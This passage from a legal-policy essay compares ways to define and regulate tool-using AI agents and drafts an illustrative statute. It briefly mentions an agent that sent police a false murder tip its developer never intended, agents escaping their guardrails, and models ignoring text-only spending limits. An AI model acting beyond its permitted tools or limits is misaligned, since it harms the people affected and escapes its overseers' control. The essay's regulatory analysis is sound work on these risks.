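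These objections are strong against giving a whole agent one level, but weaker against grading its actions separately. An agent might send emails without asking but need approval for every payment, so it makes little sense to average these into a single level, such as Level 3.

An agent's level of autonomy is also a poor measure of how dangerous it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that runs all day without supervision but can use only a calculator. It is highly autonomous but can do very little. Another agent has many tools but regularly asks its user for feedback, so it is less autonomous but could do more damage.

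Interface partly avoids this problem by including access to tools in its scale, but the scale then combines tool access with other factors in one number. It would probably give the home-device agent a low level because the agent performs a few narrow tasks through fixed connections. The user would then be mostly liable for an oven fire, although the developer could have limited how long the oven stayed on.

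A statute would also have to specify which scale of levels it used. Feng and colleagues define their own five levels by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer), so a Level 3 agent on one scale need not be Level 3 on the other.

Osmond and Jego (2026) reject levels altogether in *Mind The Gap*. After comparing eleven legal and policy frameworks, they argue that an agent differs from a chatbot in structure, because software around the model repeatedly carries out the model's requests and returns the results. They are right about what makes something an agent. But they also describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step before the software acts, and a developer can require that step for every action, some actions or none. Supervision is therefore still a matter of degree, and lawmakers have good reason to take it into account.

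### Letting the action trigger the duty

Nannini and colleagues start from what an agent can do. Their method was written for companies complying with existing EU law, but a legislature could use the same structure. A company lists every external action its agent can perform, the data it can reach, the systems it connects to and the people whose rights it can affect. It then asks four questions about each tool:

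1. Does the tool process personal data?
2. Does it connect to a smart device or a related service?
3. Does it publish or moderate content on a platform?
4. Does it operate in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance?

Each "yes" points to a law, and the company uses the answers to list its duties. The agent's body and internal design do not matter. The company asks the questions again when the agent gets a new tool, so this approach suits agents that gain new abilities without any change to their model.

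The questions help a company find existing duties. For the home-device agent, the record of when a front door opens is personal data, so data protection law applies. The heater is a connected device, so the EU's Data Act may give the user a right to the data it generates. But neither duty would prevent an oven fire, and a legislature would still have to create any duties that are missing.

A list of triggers also has to describe the underlying laws correctly. Nannini and colleagues describe a financial agent that recommends selling based on outdated data, which costs the client a lot of money. They treat this as a case for strict liability under the EU's new product liability rules. Those rules do not compensate purely financial losses, so the client would probably need another basis for the claim.

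The main practical weakness is that an inventory can go out of date while the agent is running, because some agents find and connect to tools that were not in their original catalogue. Nannini and colleagues warn that an assessment made before sale may then no longer match the tools the agent uses. The developer may also have no contract with the suppliers of the new tools.

Even a fixed inventory does not show how an agent might combine its tools. If an agent can choose among ten tools at each of six steps, there are up to a million possible sequences, too many to test individually. Some entries also cover many different actions. An agent can use a web browser to order oats, withdraw a benefit claim or send the police a false tip.

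For that reason, a law may need to cover combinations of capabilities. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority has adopted a rule of thumb from security research that an agent should not combine processing untrusted input, access to sensitive data and actions that affect people without human oversight. The form-filling agent does all three if it reads an unfamiliar web page, opens the user's medical records and submits a disability claim. It might not do all three when renewing a library card. The rule can therefore separate risky from trivial uses of an agent that has no moving parts.

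### Putting robots and software in one classification

In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose a single classification for robots and AI agents. They score each system as minimal, moderate or deep in four dimensions: computing, physical action, social relationships and thinking. They then use the pattern of scores to place the system in one of three tiers, each with its own duties.

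| Tier | Pattern | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Confined actors, such as industrial arms and recommendation algorithms | One or two dimensions; minimal social role | Stricter product liability and safety certification |
| Socially aware interactors, such as companion robots and AI tutors | Three or more dimensions; at least a moderate social role | Duties of care towards users, transparency, and limits on arbitrary shutdown |
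| Fully integrated agents, mostly still hypothetical | Deep in all four dimensions, with long-term goals | A limited form of legal personhood |

This approach treats software and machines consistently and covers a harm that robot law usually leaves out. A cleaning robot could become an elderly person's main companion without any technical change, and that person might suffer if the manufacturer suddenly switched it off. Ning and Ding propose reassessing systems after major updates, after a period such as 12 months, or when people report that a relationship has changed. Manufacturers would assess their own products first, and accredited auditors would check the results.

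The classification suits the six test cases much less well because it prioritizes the social dimension. The buying agent hardly has a social role, so it would probably stay in the lowest tier even if it could empty a bank account. Yet even that tier requires safety certification, which might be reasonable for an industrial arm but seems excessive for an agent that renews library cards.

The drone-flying agent may not fit any tier. Together with its drone, it scores at least moderately for computing, physical action and thinking, but minimally for social relationships. A confined actor scores that high on fewer dimensions, and the next tier requires a larger social role. Ning and Ding would presumably call the agent a confined actor, but it doesn't meet the criteria in their table. The robot-controlling and car-driving agents have the same problem.

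Ning and Ding acknowledge that nobody has validated their combined scores, that the boundaries need more precision, and that manufacturers might hide a product's social role to stay in a lower tier. They add that systems that rarely deal with people, such as trading algorithms, may need different measures.

Ning and Ding's proposed rights for machines need care. A rule against arbitrary shutdown could protect a lonely user, but it must not delay a recall or an emergency stop. Legal personhood for agents is harder to defend. Ning and Ding cite the objection that companies could use it to avoid responsibility, and a software agent with no money cannot compensate anyone.

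### An illustrative definition

A drafter could combine the more useful parts of these proposals. The following text is only an illustration and comes from no law or bill:

> A tool-using agent is software that pursues a goal by generating actions that no person specified individually and carrying them out through tools, wherever the software runs. This law applies to an agent whose tools let it do any of the following without a person approving the particular action:
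>
> (a) operate a machine or device in a way that could seriously injure someone;
>
> (b) spend more than €200 of a person's money in a day; or
>
> (c) submit, change or withdraw a statement to a public authority.
>
> A limit on the agent counts only if software outside the model enforces it. The business that gives the agent access to a tool owes the duties that apply to that tool.

The opening sentence keeps the foundation's idea of unspecified actions but doesn't require a robot. It excludes a thermostat because the maker specified what it does. The words about approval apply the test of autonomy to each action separately, and the list makes the law depend on the agent's possible effects. The duties could differ by effect, with a separate stop control for (a), a fixed spending cap for (b), and a record and a pause before submission for (c).

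The rule about limits reflects advice from Nannini and colleagues to restrict an agent's permissions outside the model. An instruction such as "never spend more than €60" is only text the model processes, so the model may still try to place a larger order. A payment program that refuses orders above €60 enforces the limit whatever the model outputs.

Some existing wording would make this worse. Osmond and Jego's definition, derived from the documentation of six AI developers, ends by describing an agent as "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails". That is a reasonable description of normal use, but in a statute it could exclude an agent that had escaped its restrictions, the case where the law would matter most.

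Inclusions and omissions count as wrong in the table if they don't fit the law's assumed purpose, which is to prevent actions that nobody approved from seriously injuring people, costing a household a large sum or damaging someone's dealings with the state. This favors the illustration, which starts from the same purpose. Each agent in the table acts without asking for approval, and the foundation's column uses the option that covers software alone.

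| Agent | Controller apart from body | Autonomy levels | Action inventory | Three tiers | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form-filling | Omission | Covered on the open web; wrong inclusion of trivial forms | Data protection applies; omission of most mistaken submissions | Lowest tier; wrong inclusion of trivial forms | Covered for public authorities; wrong inclusion of library cards; omission of forms for private insurers |
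| Buying | Omission | Covered on the open web | Data and payment rules apply; probable omission of overspending | Lowest tier | Covered above €200; omission of small losses to many people |
| Home-device | Omission | Probable omission because of its low level | Data rules apply; omission of fire risk | Probably lowest tier | Covered for the oven; omission of a theft after it unlocks the door |
| Robot-controlling | Covered | Doubtful; one machine but many tasks | Covered through machinery law | Omission, read literally | Covered, unless a separate control prevents serious injury |
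| Drone-flying | Intended omission; left to drone law | Doubtful; narrow task but little supervision | Covered through aviation law | Omission, read literally | Covered; wrong inclusion if drone law already imposes the same duty |
| Car-driving | Intended omission; left to vehicle law | Doubtful, for the same reason | Covered through vehicle law | Omission, read literally | Covered; wrong inclusion if vehicle law already imposes the same duty |

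A drafter could fix some of the illustration's mistakes. Exempting aircraft and road vehicles would prevent duplication if the laws that already cover them impose equivalent duties. Adding the Spanish rule on sensitive data would exclude most library cards, but it would also exclude the false murder tip in Philadelphia, which used no sensitive data. The broader wording therefore seems preferable.

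The approval test is easier to abuse. A developer could avoid the law by adding an approval button that users press without reading the screen. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who review an AI system's suggestions will eventually approve them without checking. A law could require the approval screen to state the price or the physical effect, but it could not ensure that tired users read it.

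Placing the duties on the business that connects the tool has a similar limit. That business can usually add a spending cap, but it may not know how the underlying model tends to fail. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated user primarily responsible while giving other companies duties that match their knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Here, that could mean requiring the model's supplier to disclose known failures. The law would still not cover a hobbyist who connects an agent to a robot arm themselves, because no business gave the agent access.

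The browser is the hardest problem because an agent that can open any website can probably submit a form to a public authority. Paragraph (c) would therefore cover most web agents, including a buying agent whose developer never intended it to contact the government. The developer could avoid this by making the browser software require approval before it submits a form to an official website, but no complete list of those websites exists. Counting only the uses that the developer intended would be simpler, but it would have excluded the agent that sent the false tip, because Anthropic never intended that agent to contact the police.
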